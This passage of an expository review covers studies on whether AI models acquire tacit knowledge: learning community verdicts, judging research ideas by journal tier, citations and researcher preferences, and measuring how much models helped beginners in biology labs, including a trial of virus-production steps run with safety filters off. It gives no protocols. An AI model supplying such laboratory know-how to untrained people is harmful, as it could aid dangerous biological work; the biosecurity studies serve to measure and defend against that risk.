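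Judgements about quality are harder to classify, because people may agree about which work is good without being able to explain why. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tested how much of this agreement a model can learn that written criteria miss. They collected 2.8 million texts on which people had passed 317 million judgements, for example by voting for an answer, accepting an article or giving a story an award. For each of 42 tasks, they compared three ways of predicting the judgements:

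- Programs that carry out definite checks, such as counting how many failing tests a change to some software repairs.
- These programs together with written criteria, which a language model applies to each text.
- A language model fine-tuned on the texts and the judgements themselves.

The fine-tuned model predicted the judgements better than the programs and criteria did in every field. In coding, mathematics, journalism and law, the programs and criteria captured at least 85% of the preferences that people shared, but the figure was as low as 61% for some tasks in creative writing and peer review. The gap was widest when a whole community had voted, and it tended to grow with the number of people involved (correlation 0.46). One would expect this from Collins's idea of collective knowledge, but Spangher and colleagues say they have only ruled out some other explanations, not shown that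 the gap consists of tacit knowledge.

One such explanation is that they had simply missed some good criteria. Algorithms had proposed the criteria over several rounds, after a language model looked at examples of texts that people had liked and disliked. Spangher and colleagues estimated the most that further rounds could add:

remaining improvement ≤ G × μ/(1 − μ) + allowance

Here G is how much the latest round improved the predictions, and μ is the share of its proposals that had not come up before. The allowance covers rare criteria that turn out to be unusually valuable. If the latest round added 1 percentage point and a fifth of its proposals were new, further rounds could add at most 0.2/0.8, or 0.25 points, plus the allowance. The 0.25 points is the total if each further round added a fifth as much as the one before.

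The estimate covers only criteria that the same algorithms would eventually have found. An experienced editor might name others in a careful interview, like those with Sullivan's surgeons, so some of the gap may be relational tacit knowledge.

Still, the results make it plausible that a model can learn unwritten standards from a community's writing if it also has the community's verdicts. Ordinary training text contains many such verdicts, including citations, reviews and angry replies. The fringe paper is a hard case because the physicists rejected it by saying nothing. The lack of citations is visible in the literature, but as Collins and Thorne point out, other scientists hardly ever cite most published papers. A model could not tell from the silence alone whether physicists had rejected a paper or found it dull.

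The physicists might have discussed the paper with colleagues over coffee. Collins and Thorne concede that speech is only a temporary barrier, since developers could soon train models on conversations, or even place one in a community such as the gravitational-wave physicists. They think this would be dangerous because scientists control who takes part in their discussions, while a model that learned from everybody's conversations would have no such boundary.

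Collins is not a physicist, but he learned enough by listening to gravitational-wave researchers over decades that he twice passed a test in which he had to answer questions as one of them would. He and Thorne say he still lacks something because he had no general training in physics before joining the specialists. They expect a model would lack it too, unless it was trained on the material in a similar order.

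These objections concern which conversations a model has access to and in what order, and developers can change both. Collins and Thorne also count emails between colleagues who know each other as part of spoken discussion. Emails are text, so the obstacle is more that outsiders can't see these discussions than that people speak instead of writing. A laboratory could give a model its emails and recordings of its meetings, but the recordings would still leave out what people show each other without speaking, such as the frame that held the TEA laser's capacitor in place.

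### New proofs and old writing

Collins and Thorne conclude that models seem to be getting cleverer only because human writing is changing. They accept that better designs and training methods help, but maintain that models fail as soon as they meet new kinds of questions that people have not discussed in writing. This general claim is false. In 2026 models proved theorems that no mathematician had proved before, so there were no written proofs for them to learn from.

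Collins and Thorne make an exception for what they call hypernormal science, in which researchers agree so completely about methods and assumptions that progress consists of solving large numbers of set puzzles. They give molecular biology as an example and accept that computers can contribute there, as they do in games with fixed rules.

Mathematics fits part of this description, since mathematicians largely agree about what counts as a proof and a computer can check many proofs. Developers can therefore use reinforcement learning to reward correct proofs without waiting for people to write new ones. But Collins and Thorne also say that hypernormal work is limited only by time and resources and does not need creativity, which is an odd description of problems that generations of mathematicians had failed to solve. If they call a field hypernormal whenever a model succeeds in it, no success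 could be evidence against their view.

They could defend a narrower claim, that models can go beyond human writing when something other than a community's opinion shows whether they have succeeded. Their argument about the fringe paper would still hold, because no program can check whether a paper is worth a physicist's time. Parts of mathematics also depend on the community's opinion, since mathematicians choose which answers to vote for and which work to honour. On the mathematical tasks that Spangher and colleagues studied, the programs and written criteria missed between 8% and 26% of those preferences.

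## How well models judge research ideas

Scientists need research taste, the ability to judge which questions and approaches are worth pursuing before they know how the work will turn out. Much of this ability is tacit, so it is a good test of whether models acquire practitioners' judgement.

In 2026, several groups tested how well models judge research ideas, and their results seem to conflict. In one study, small models sorted research ideas better than journal editors did. In another, almost every leading model did about as well as random guessing. Nobody can directly measure how good an untested idea is, so each group used a measurable proxy for quality, such as the journal that published the work. Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in these proxies and in how the researchers asked the question.

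### Learning from journals and citations

In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) trained models on records of which journals published what. They argue that these records contain collective tacit knowledge in Collins's sense. Individual reviewers often disagree about a paper, but a field's journals together sort its work fairly consistently.

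Their most detailed study was in management research:

1. Specialists sorted 19 journals into four tiers: exceptional, strong, fair and limited.
2. A language model rewrote each article as a pitch of 120 to 150 words, leaving out the results, the authors and the journal.
3. The researchers fine-tuned models on 4,479 pitches, each labelled with its journal's tier.
4. They tested the models on 120 pitches from later articles, 30 from each tier.

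They also gave the test to 48 journal editors and editorial board members, 174 junior researchers, and 11 frontier models (the most capable general models of the time). The people and the frontier models worked from written criteria for novelty and usefulness. Random guessing would place 25% of the pitches correctly.

| Judge | Pitches in the correct tier |
|---|---|
| Best fine-tuned model | 59.2% |
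| Majority vote of the editors | 41.6% |
| Majority vote of the junior researchers | 40.8% |
| Average individual editor | 36.2% |
| Average frontier model | 31.1% |

The best fine-tuned model was Qwen3-4B, a small model that trains in about an hour on one chip. Only about three editors rated each pitch, and their majority vote covers the 89 pitches without a tie. Some advantage over individual editors is unsurprising, because a model fitted to many people's decisions can smooth out their inconsistencies, as Goldberg's models did. In seven other social sciences, the best fine-tuned models scored from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology.

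Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, used citations instead. From 2.1 million papers they built 720,341 pairs, each with two papers from the same field and period, one of which had many more citations. A model read both titles and abstracts, wrote out its reasoning and chose a paper. In reinforcement learning, it earned a reward of 1 for choosing the more cited paper and 0 otherwise. The algorithm then compared several attempts at the same pair:

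advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If six of eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt then has an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one has −1.73. Training favours attempts with a positive advantage.

Tong and colleagues tested the models on 1,000 new pairs. They showed each pair in both orders and counted an answer as correct only if the model chose the right paper both times. Training raised the accuracy of their best model from 69.7% to 82.7%. The trained model did about as well on papers from 2025, after the training period, and was also better at predicting which of two conference submissions had received higher review scores. The gains persisted when both papers in a pair were linked to the same researcher, so the model had not simply learned to recognise the topics of famous research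 groups.

However, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on the same test without this training. Frontier models therefore look nearly as good as a specially trained model in this study, but almost useless in Gong and colleagues' study.

Tong and colleagues also used rewards from a trained judge to train a second model to propose research ideas. Three frontier models preferred its ideas 81.5% of the time over those of the untrained version, but nobody carried out the ideas to test whether they were good.

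### What journal tiers and citations leave out

Whether a journal accepts a paper depends on how well the research was done as well as on the idea. A good idea may end up in a minor journal because of poor data, and an ordinary one may reach a top journal through excellent work. The pitches left out the quality of the work, so even a perfect judge of ideas would have placed some in the wrong tier.

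Gong and colleagues asked the editors to rate the quality of each idea, then marked their answers against the tier of the journal where the paper appeared. An editor who recognised a good idea that had been handled badly would have lost a point. The score of 41.6% therefore shows that editors often cannot tell from a short pitch where a paper appeared, but it does not show that they are poor judges of ideas. Gong and colleagues describe journal tier as a proxy for a field's evaluation, and warn that their models may inherit a bias towards incremental work.

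A model might also succeed by recognising which kind of journal would publish a pitch. For example, one pitch describes an experiment on whether recruiters think less of applicants who list video gaming on their CVs. A model trained on thousands of labelled examples could learn which journals tend to publish such experiments without learning to judge whether this one was worth doing.

Gong and colleagues reply that models without fine-tuning did little better than chance, even though their training data probably included information about journal rankings. This doesn't settle the matter, because a model may need labelled examples before it can use such clues. When the researchers named journals in the prompt, frontier models often listed likely journals and matched the pitch to them by topic and style, but they still did worse than the fine-tuned models.

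The models trained on management also did poorly in the other seven fields, averaging between 32.4% and 37.9%. Each field may have its own standards, or the models may have mostly learned the habits of management journals. A larger fine-tuned model, GPT-4.1, still scored 49.2% on management pitches cut to about 50 words, so it did not depend entirely on details of presentation. A better test would be to leave some journals out of the training data and check whether the model could still place their articles.

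Citations have similar problems. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) object that citations and journal decisions reflect authors' visibility and connections more than the quality of their research. In an example from Tong and colleagues, the model correctly picks a paper on a training algorithm over one on making synthetic data. The reasons it gives include the papers' dates, "citation momentum" and how long each topic is likely to stay in use. This is sensible forecasting, but someone could make the same forecast and still think the less popular paper was better.

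### Ranking ideas and drawing the line

Gong and colleagues ran a second test that explains much of the difference between their results and Tong and colleagues'. They showed models two management pitches at a time and asked which was better. A fine-tuned version of GPT-4.1 chose the one from the higher tier in 84.3% of 300 pairs. Models without fine-tuning did nearly as well:

| Model | Correct tier, out of four | Better of two pitches |
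|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned | 55.0% | 84.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31.0% | 78.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.8% | 77.3% |
| Guessing | 25% | 50% |

A model that ranked all 120 pitches perfectly but called every one of them "strong" would get every comparison right and only 25% of the tiers right. The real models made this kind of mistake. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches in one tier, and six of the 11 frontier models never used the lowest tier.

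Before any fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 chose the better pitch 76.0% of the time, so training on journal tiers improved its ranking by about eight points. The gain on the four-tier test was much larger, but most of it seems to come from learning the cutoffs between tiers of management journals. Knowing these cutoffs is also part of an editor's judgement, but a smaller part than the figures of 59.2% and 31.1% suggest.

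The editors also had trouble telling the tiers apart. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, their exact labels scored only 0.047. A measure that gives less weight to disagreements between neighbouring tiers than between distant ones gave 0.307. The pairwise test included no people, so it is unknown whether the fine-tuned model would beat editors at comparing ideas.

Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) found the same difficulty in *SoundnessBench*, where models had to approve or reject research proposals. They took 1,099 proposals from papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, removed the results, and asked 12 models whether the planned experiments could properly test each hypothesis. With an ordinary prompt, the models approved 91.8% of the proposals that reviewers had rated sound, but also 74.0% of those rated unsound. With a prompt that told them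 to reject anything doubtful, they approved only 36.2% of the sound proposals and 19.9% of the unsound ones, and GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal.

Averaging the share of sound proposals the models approved and the share of unsound ones they rejected gives 58.9% with the first prompt and 58.2% with the second, where guessing would give 50%. The stricter prompt changed how readily the models approved proposals but, on average, did not help them tell good designs from bad ones. The conference reviewers had seen the full papers, which could have revealed problems that the proposals did not. But machine-learning researchers also judged 327 of the proposals without seeing the results, and the models still approved 64.8% of those the researchers considered unsound.

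### Confidence and written reasoning

An editor could use an imperfect model more safely if its confidence indicated when it was likely to be wrong. Gong and colleagues measured a model's confidence as the probability it assigned to its chosen tier. In all eight fields, the fine-tuned models' confidence was higher when they were right. On the 10% of pitches where their confidence was highest, their accuracy averaged 94.6%. The editors' confidence did not reliably predict whether they were right. Gong and colleagues suggest letting a model handle the clearest cases and sending the rest to reviewers.

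A model's confidence is well calibrated if it is right on about 70% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 70%. Gong and colleagues sorted the answers into ten groups by confidence and combined the errors as follows:

calibration error = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

In management, the calibration error was 0.096 for the fine-tuned GPT-4.1-nano and 0.358 for Qwen3-4B, the most accurate model in that field. If Qwen3-4B was overconfident in every group, its average confidence was about 95% while its accuracy was 59%. An editor could still use its confidence to decide which pitches to read first, but could not treat the percentages as the probability that it was right. Good calibration also doesn't correct for the proxy standard, because a model may be rightly confident that a top journal would publish a paper without being able to judge whether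 the paper deserves publication.

The researchers also used reinforcement learning to train a model to write a chain of thought before naming a tier. It reached 40.3%, while the models they fine-tuned to give the tier directly reached 55.0% to 59.2%. GPT-5.5 also did no better with extended reasoning, scoring 31.2% across the eight fields with it and 32.3% without it. Gong and colleagues take this as a sign that such judgement is easier to learn from examples than from reasoning in words.

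Their comparison is somewhat unfair to the reasoning model. Its reward was 1 point for the right tier, 0.3 for a neighbouring tier and nothing otherwise. Always answering "strong" would earn an average of 0.4 points and always answering "exceptional" would earn 0.325, although both answers would be right a quarter of the time. The reward therefore encouraged the model to choose a middle tier when uncertain. The researchers also averaged the accuracy of several sampled answers from the reasoning model, but used only the most probable tier from the other models. Using the most probable tier usually gives a higher score.

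Tong and colleagues' model also reasons in writing, and it learned to predict citations well. They had about 160 times as many labelled examples as Gong and colleagues, and each question had only two possible answers. So written reasoning does not prevent a model from learning this kind of judgement, though Gong and colleagues' results suggest it may not help when there are only a few thousand examples.

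### Agreeing with other researchers

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked researchers which ideas they preferred, rather than relying on journals and citations. The project, from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, concerned AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. One question was what research would help when defences do well on standard tests but fail against new attacks.

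Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four judging the proposals for each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and could revise their scores. Before the discussions, other researchers agreed with a given researcher's preference 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. Afterwards, they agreed 68% of the time when the researcher felt strongly confident in the preference. Discussion did not help overall, since agreement across all confidence levels was then 49%.

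The discussions show why. In 17% of the disagreements, one person had misread the proposal, which a colleague can easily point out. In 23%, the researchers expected different results. They disagreed, for example, about how widely a technique would work, and an hour of talk is unlikely to settle whether it will work on future AI systems. In another 21%, they gave different weight to qualities such as importance and novelty.

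For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept pairs in which one researcher felt strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart. They also limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. Other researchers agreed with the first researcher's preference in an estimated 77% of these pairs, and the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed in 60%. The other models scored as low as 41%, and none of them was clearly better than chance. They included Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest on general tests of AI agents.

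With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. The models also partly misunderstood the task, often focusing on how well a proposal answered the original question although the instructions said not to. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If its overall score of 60% comes from the same runs, it got only about four of the other 18 right. Removing the question from the prompt raised models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points.

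The comparison also favours the researchers, because they had discussed the proposals with a colleague while each model worked alone. The 77% estimate applies only to pairs on which someone felt sure. On ordinary pairs the researchers hardly agreed, so there was little shared taste for a model to learn. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the test cannot show whether the researchers or the models preferred the more productive ones.

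Trehan and Chopra tested models' judgment against authors' own plans. They described a machine-learning project to a model and offered two next steps, one that the project's authors had recommended and one from a similar paper. Eight models saw each of 80 pairs in both orders and chose the authors' step both times for 45.0% to 67.5% of the pairs, depending on the model. In a small pilot, people who saw each pair in only one order chose the authors' step 61.1% of the time.

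The authors' step was also closer in content to the project's description in 80% of the pairs. A simple program that compared the texts would therefore have agreed with the authors more often than any of the models did. A model can score well on such a test by noticing which step fits the project, without being able to tell which is more promising.

### Proposing ideas instead of judging them

A researcher also needs taste to come up with ideas. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025 and had them write research proposals. They then compared more than 90,000 proposals with papers that researchers in those areas published in 2026.

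A language model summarised each paper and proposal in five parts: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. For each paper, the researchers retrieved the five most similar proposals, and another model checked which parts of the paper any of them matched. Rare matches counted for more, with this weight for each part:

weight = −log₂ p

Here p is the share of 2026 papers that match another 2026 paper on that part. In machine learning systems, 43% of papers had a match on motivation and 7% on research plan, so the weights are about 1.2 for motivation and 3.8 for research plan.

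Researchers in the same area often publish different ideas, so Zhong and colleagues also compared the 2026 papers with one another to set a human level, which was 13.56% in machine learning systems. Proposals from Qwen3.8-27B, when given topics, scored 1.38% in that area, or about 10% of the human level. Across all models and areas, proposals averaged 18% of the human level for ideas and 26% for the literature cited. Models matched the problems people worked on much more often than the approaches people took.

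The comparison put the models at a disadvantage in two ways. In machine learning systems, each paper could be matched with any of more than 5,000 other papers but only 300 proposals. Zhong and colleagues tested the effect of this by having two models write up to 17 times as many proposals, and the scores still levelled off well below the human level. People who published in August 2026 could also have read work from earlier that year, which the models could not look up. That access could explain part of the gap, although models whose training data might have included 2026 papers matched fewer ideas than the two older models.

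Llama 4 Scout matched the most ideas, but human reviewers gave it the worst ratings, so a high matching score does not show that a model has good ideas. Llama 4 Scout may have written vaguer proposals, which are easier to match.

Eleven reviewers rated 192 documents, half of them proposals and half papers, without being told which were which. On a scale from 0 to 100, the proposals averaged 38.5 overall and the papers 49.5. The difference was largest for expected success (50.4 for proposals and 70.7 for papers) and small for presentation. Reviewers rated DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proposals above the papers for soundness and contribution, but below them for expected success.

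Reviewers guessed that AI had produced 86% of the proposals, which may have lowered the proposals' ratings, though they guessed the same about 39% of the papers. The papers also had an advantage because their authors had already tried the ideas and found results worth publishing, while nobody had tried the models' ideas.

Proposals that matched no paper scored lowest on expected success, at 46.6. Zhong and colleagues conclude that these were weak ideas rather than overlooked opportunities, which is probably true of most of them. But the reviewers came from the research community whose choices served as the standard, so an idea that the community had wrongly overlooked might look unpromising to them too.

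### When an experiment can settle the matter

Models do much better when they can test their choices. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave 20 models eight AI research problems. Each model designed an experiment, a separate coding system ran it and reported the results, and the model decided what to try next. Sherburn measured taste by how much computing a model needed to reach an expert's score, so a model that needed half as much as another counted as having twice the taste.

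For each problem, the standard was the best attempt by at least two human experts. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 did 2.3 times as well, meaning it needed about 43% as much computing. With only eight problems, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.37, but even at 1.15 the model would have done better than the experts.

These problems meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions for reliable judgement much better than a choice between proposals does. The model learns within hours whether an experiment helped, from a measured score rather than other people's opinions. Sherburn also chose the problems in advance, so the test does not show whether Opus 5.5 would have picked ones worth solving.

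### Where the conflict comes from

The studies differ in almost everything that could affect the result:

| Study | Special training | Task | Proxy standard | Human baseline | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues, tiers | Pitches labelled by journal tier | Place a pitch in one of four tiers | Journal tier | 41.6% | 59.2% trained, 38.8% untrained |
| Gong and colleagues, pairs | The same | Choose the better of two pitches | Journal tier | None | 84.3% trained, 78.7% untrained |
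| Tong and colleagues | Pairs labelled by citations | Choose the more cited of two papers | Citations | None in the main results | 82.7% trained, 81.6% untrained |
| Baig and colleagues | None | Choose the better of two proposals | A researcher's confident preference | 77% | 60% |
| Trehan and Chopra | None | Choose a project's next step | The authors' recommendation | 61.1% in a pilot | 67.5% |
| Zhong and colleagues | None | Write proposals | Papers published the next year | 100% by definition | 18% on average for ideas |
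| Ho and colleagues | None | Approve or reject a proposal | Reviewers' soundness scores | None | On average, approved 74.0% of unsound proposals |
| Sherburn | None | Design a series of experiments | Measured results | 1, the best expert | 2.3 |

The largest difference in results comes from the form of the question. Frontier models averaged about 31% when they had to name one of four tiers, but scored between 69% and 82% when they compared two published works. They can often tell which work is better without knowing where a field sets the boundaries between tiers. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples teaches them those boundaries, and probably some of the habits of particular journals.

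IdeaTaste conflicts with the other results less than it seems to, because people, too, can be good critics but have few ideas of their own. TasteVal was the only test that gave models quick feedback.

Frontier models do well on pairs of published papers but badly on TASTE's pairs of proposals, and this gap is harder to explain. Unreliable labels cannot fully explain it, since other researchers agreed with the labels about 77% of the time. One possible reason is that a single model wrote all of TASTE's proposals and filtered out those it considered weak, so the remaining ones may have differed mainly in ways that models do not notice. Published papers vary more, and they contain signs of topic and fashion that help to predict their journal or citations. Another possible reason is that the safety researchers knew things about their field that the models had not learned.

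Baig and colleagues could separate these explanations by testing the same models on proposals that people wrote. If the models still did no better than chance, the way TASTE selected its proposals would not be the cause. With a larger set of researchers' preferences, someone could also fine-tune a model on them, as Gong and colleagues did with journal tiers. The few examples that Baig and colleagues put in their prompts helped only some models, and the models often used them to guess which techniques a particular researcher liked.

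## Whether written advice gives beginners laboratory skill

In TasteVal, models designed experiments and a coding system ran them. In a biology laboratory, a person usually has to carry out the experiment, and a good plan is of little use if that person contaminates the samples. Researchers study this problem by measuring novice uplift, which is how much better beginners do at a task with an AI model than with ordinary internet resources.

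### Why biology became the test

Governments and AI companies worry that a model could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. Many specialists thought such a person would lack skill more than information. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, call the skills needed for complex procedures one of the main barriers. Some of these skills are somatic tacit knowledge, such as a steady hand.

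By early 2025, models had plenty of information about laboratory work. The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical problems that virologists run into at work, and each question requires picking out all the true statements from a list. According to Luca Righetti, writing for METR, which tests what AI systems can do, OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialities. The UK government's AI Security Institute also reported, in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, that the best models were up to 90% better than human experts at helping to troubleshoot laboratory experiments.

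But specialists write the questions in such tests and supply the relevant facts in the right technical terms. MYCIN had the same advantage, since it received written summaries of patients a doctor had already examined. A beginner at the bench has to notice that something is wrong and describe it before she can ask for help.

### Beginners at a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave written and programming problems in biology to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Some could use only the internet, while others could also use several leading models. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

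With models, the beginners' accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure compares odds:

odds = p / (1 − p)

A 5% probability of a right answer corresponds to odds of 0.05/0.95, or 0.053. Multiplying these odds by 4.16 gives 0.22, or a probability of about 18%. The beginners therefore gave roughly three and a half times as many right answers.

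On the Virology Capabilities Test, beginners scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, while experts using the internet scored 22.2%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may have lowered their score. On a test of molecular biology, the experts outscored the beginners with models, 32.5% to 25.3%.

The best model working alone scored 49.2% on the molecular biology test, almost twice the score of the beginners who could consult it. The beginners either failed to get its best answers or didn't trust them. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

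People did no better with models on one long virology task, scoring 53.4% with them and 58.2% without. Both groups were given the published paper the task was based on. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this meant people had to read rather than search, so on other tasks the models may have helped largely by finding the right information. The result is hard to interpret because some models also refused to help with this task, and the researchers had accidentally left out part of the instructions.

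### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the largest trial of whether such advice also helps people do the work, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Everyone first took a four-hour course in using models.

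The participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory in the summer of 2025. The organisers set a goal for each of five tasks but gave no instructions beyond safety training. Participants had to work out which methods and equipment to use, and could try as often as they liked. The scientists who assessed their samples did not know which group had produced them.

Three of the tasks (cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production) modelled the main steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. The participants made a virus that cannot reproduce on its own. The researchers registered completion of all three tasks as their main outcome before the trial began.

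| Task | Internet and models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| DNA assembly | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The clearest difference was in cell culture, which means keeping cells alive and growing over several generations. The P value was 0.059, meaning that if the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in their favour about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% cutoff. People with models also succeeded about six days earlier on average.

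Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the two groups' rates in cell culture were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the P value fell to 0.025. This comparison leaves out people who dropped out, so the groups may no longer be as alike as random assignment made them. The researchers also tested several tasks, which made a chance gap in one of them more likely.

### What nine completions can show

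Only nine people completed all three core tasks, four with models and five without. The group with models succeeded 0.79 times as often as the group without (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the results are compatible with models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of participants would succeed without models and 40.4% with them. Because so few succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

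The trial is much better at ruling out a high success rate. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict the result. The median forecast was a success rate of 12% without models and 27% with them. At 27%, the group with models would have had about 21 successes instead of four. But models could still multiply the success rate by 2.25, as an increase from 12% to 27% would.

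The 17 virologists were the least accurate, with median forecasts of 30% and 40%. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner, because so much of it has become habit for them.

Hong and colleagues then combined the evidence from all five tasks to estimate a risk ratio:

risk ratio = success rate with models / success rate with internet alone

The study's statistical model allowed for differences in task difficulty and participant ability, and assumed that the effect on one task is evidence about the effect on the others. For a typical task of this kind, it estimated a risk ratio of 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 10% of beginners would complete a task with the internet alone, about 14% would do so with AI models as well, but the true figure could plausibly be from 7% to 26%.

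The estimate suggests a modest benefit, with an 85.5% probability that the models help at all. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a test they had planned in advance.

### Getting further without finishing

The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and recorded how far each person got. A larger share of the group with models completed each step, except the final step of DNA assembly. The researchers estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that models helped people get further.

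The figure of 21 out of 22 is weaker evidence than it sounds. Anyone who reaches a late step has usually completed the earlier ones, so a few people who start well can put their group ahead at every later step. Still, models seem to have helped beginners get started, which often meant finding an approach and working out what they needed.

Both groups nevertheless rated YouTube the most helpful resource, above any single model. Participants could divide their questions among several models, so the ratings do not show that YouTube helped more than the models combined. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach sterile technique, and how to judge by eye whether cells are healthy, better than text does. Collins would call this ostensive knowledge. However, unlike the physicists who worked beside Chekhov in Glasgow, someone learning from a video has no teacher watching who can correct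 her.

People with access to models sent them an average of 23 prompts a day, but found them less helpful in the eighth week than in the second. Over the same period, people without access became more convinced that models would have helped them.

### The Los Alamos pilot

Romero-Severson and colleagues had earlier run a smaller experiment at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory attempted a common three-day procedure with bacteria. Five used only the internet, and the other five used both the internet and OpenAI's o1.

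On the first attempt, three of the five people with the model finished, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, four people with the model and three without it had finished. If the model made no difference, a first-attempt gap at least this large in its favour would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Staff helped anyone who got stuck, so the pilot does not show how many would have finished alone. Romero-Severson and colleagues present the pilot as a trial run for larger studies.

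### Knowing what to do and being able to do it

Models helped beginners more with answering questions than with laboratory work. In Zhang and colleagues' study, which asked beginners for answers, models multiplied the rate of correct answers by about 3.5. The eight-week trial required beginners to produce living cells and working DNA, and models multiplied their estimated rate of success at a typical laboratory task by 1.4. Both studies used models from about the same time, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.

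This contrast fits Cath's examples of the door code and the bicycle. An answer to a written question is like the door code, since anyone who can read and type can use it at once. A description of sterile technique is more like advice on cycling, because the reader still has to practice the technique. But the studies also differed in their participants and task difficulty, so bench skill may not explain the whole difference.

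The trial's cell culture results suggest that a lack of bench skill was not the only obstacle. Cell culture depends heavily on sterile technique and a trained eye, and experts had expected beginners to need a mentor, yet more than half of the people with only the internet succeeded. Far fewer succeeded at DNA assembly, which includes a good deal of planning at a computer.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reexamined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models to find out what had gone wrong. Hong and colleagues had recorded that 56 people with access to models requested the correct materials for DNA assembly, but many of them had also requested incorrect materials and then used those. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those (41%) succeeded.

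The overall success rate of 16% therefore overstates how hard the bench work was. The 41% success rate among people who found a workable plan may understate it, because those people may also have done the work more carefully. Even with a workable plan, 17 people failed. The beginners seem to have lacked both correct advice and skill, and a better model could supply the advice.

### Is bench skill a lasting barrier?

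Scientists at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) that "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills that take very different lengths of time to learn. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and can learn to run a whole procedure in weeks to months, but needs years of experience to work out why an experiment has failed in a way that nobody has documented. They point out that thousands of students, including some still at school, learn the basic techniques every year.

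Most of those students have teachers, so their success does not show what people can learn alone. The eight-week trial is better evidence. At first, so few participants could measure liquids accurately that the organisers relaxed the standard for moving on to the next tasks. About four-fifths eventually met the full standard without a teacher. The need for somatic skill slowed these beginners, but most still learned the simpler techniques.

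Judging what to do when an experiment fails is only partly a manual skill, and it may be scarcer than manual technique. The trial did not separate the two. A person who fails to produce virus may have poor technique, a bad plan or no idea which step went wrong.

### Better users, newer models and other people

Perhaps the beginners used the models badly. Two-fifths of those with access to the models never uploaded an image, although a photograph can show things that a beginner cannot describe. In Zhang and colleagues' study, too, the models often did better alone than with a beginner directing them.

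In the trial, however, people who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were not clearly more likely to succeed at cell culture. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because struggling participants may ask more questions. Researchers could test the explanation properly by giving some participants much longer training in using models.

The models used in the trial are also out of date. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes in the transcripts, and that the older models handled badly written prompts much worse. A new trial would therefore probably find more beginners with workable plans. But Rodriguez and colleagues reanalyzed the old trial rather than running a new one, so they could not observe whether better advice would help more people finish the work.

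Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to predict the results of a repeat trial before one had been held. After learning the 2025 result, the forecasters gave a median prediction that 7% of people with models would succeed in a 2026 trial, and 11% in a 2030 trial. These forecasters had badly overestimated the first result and may since have overcorrected.

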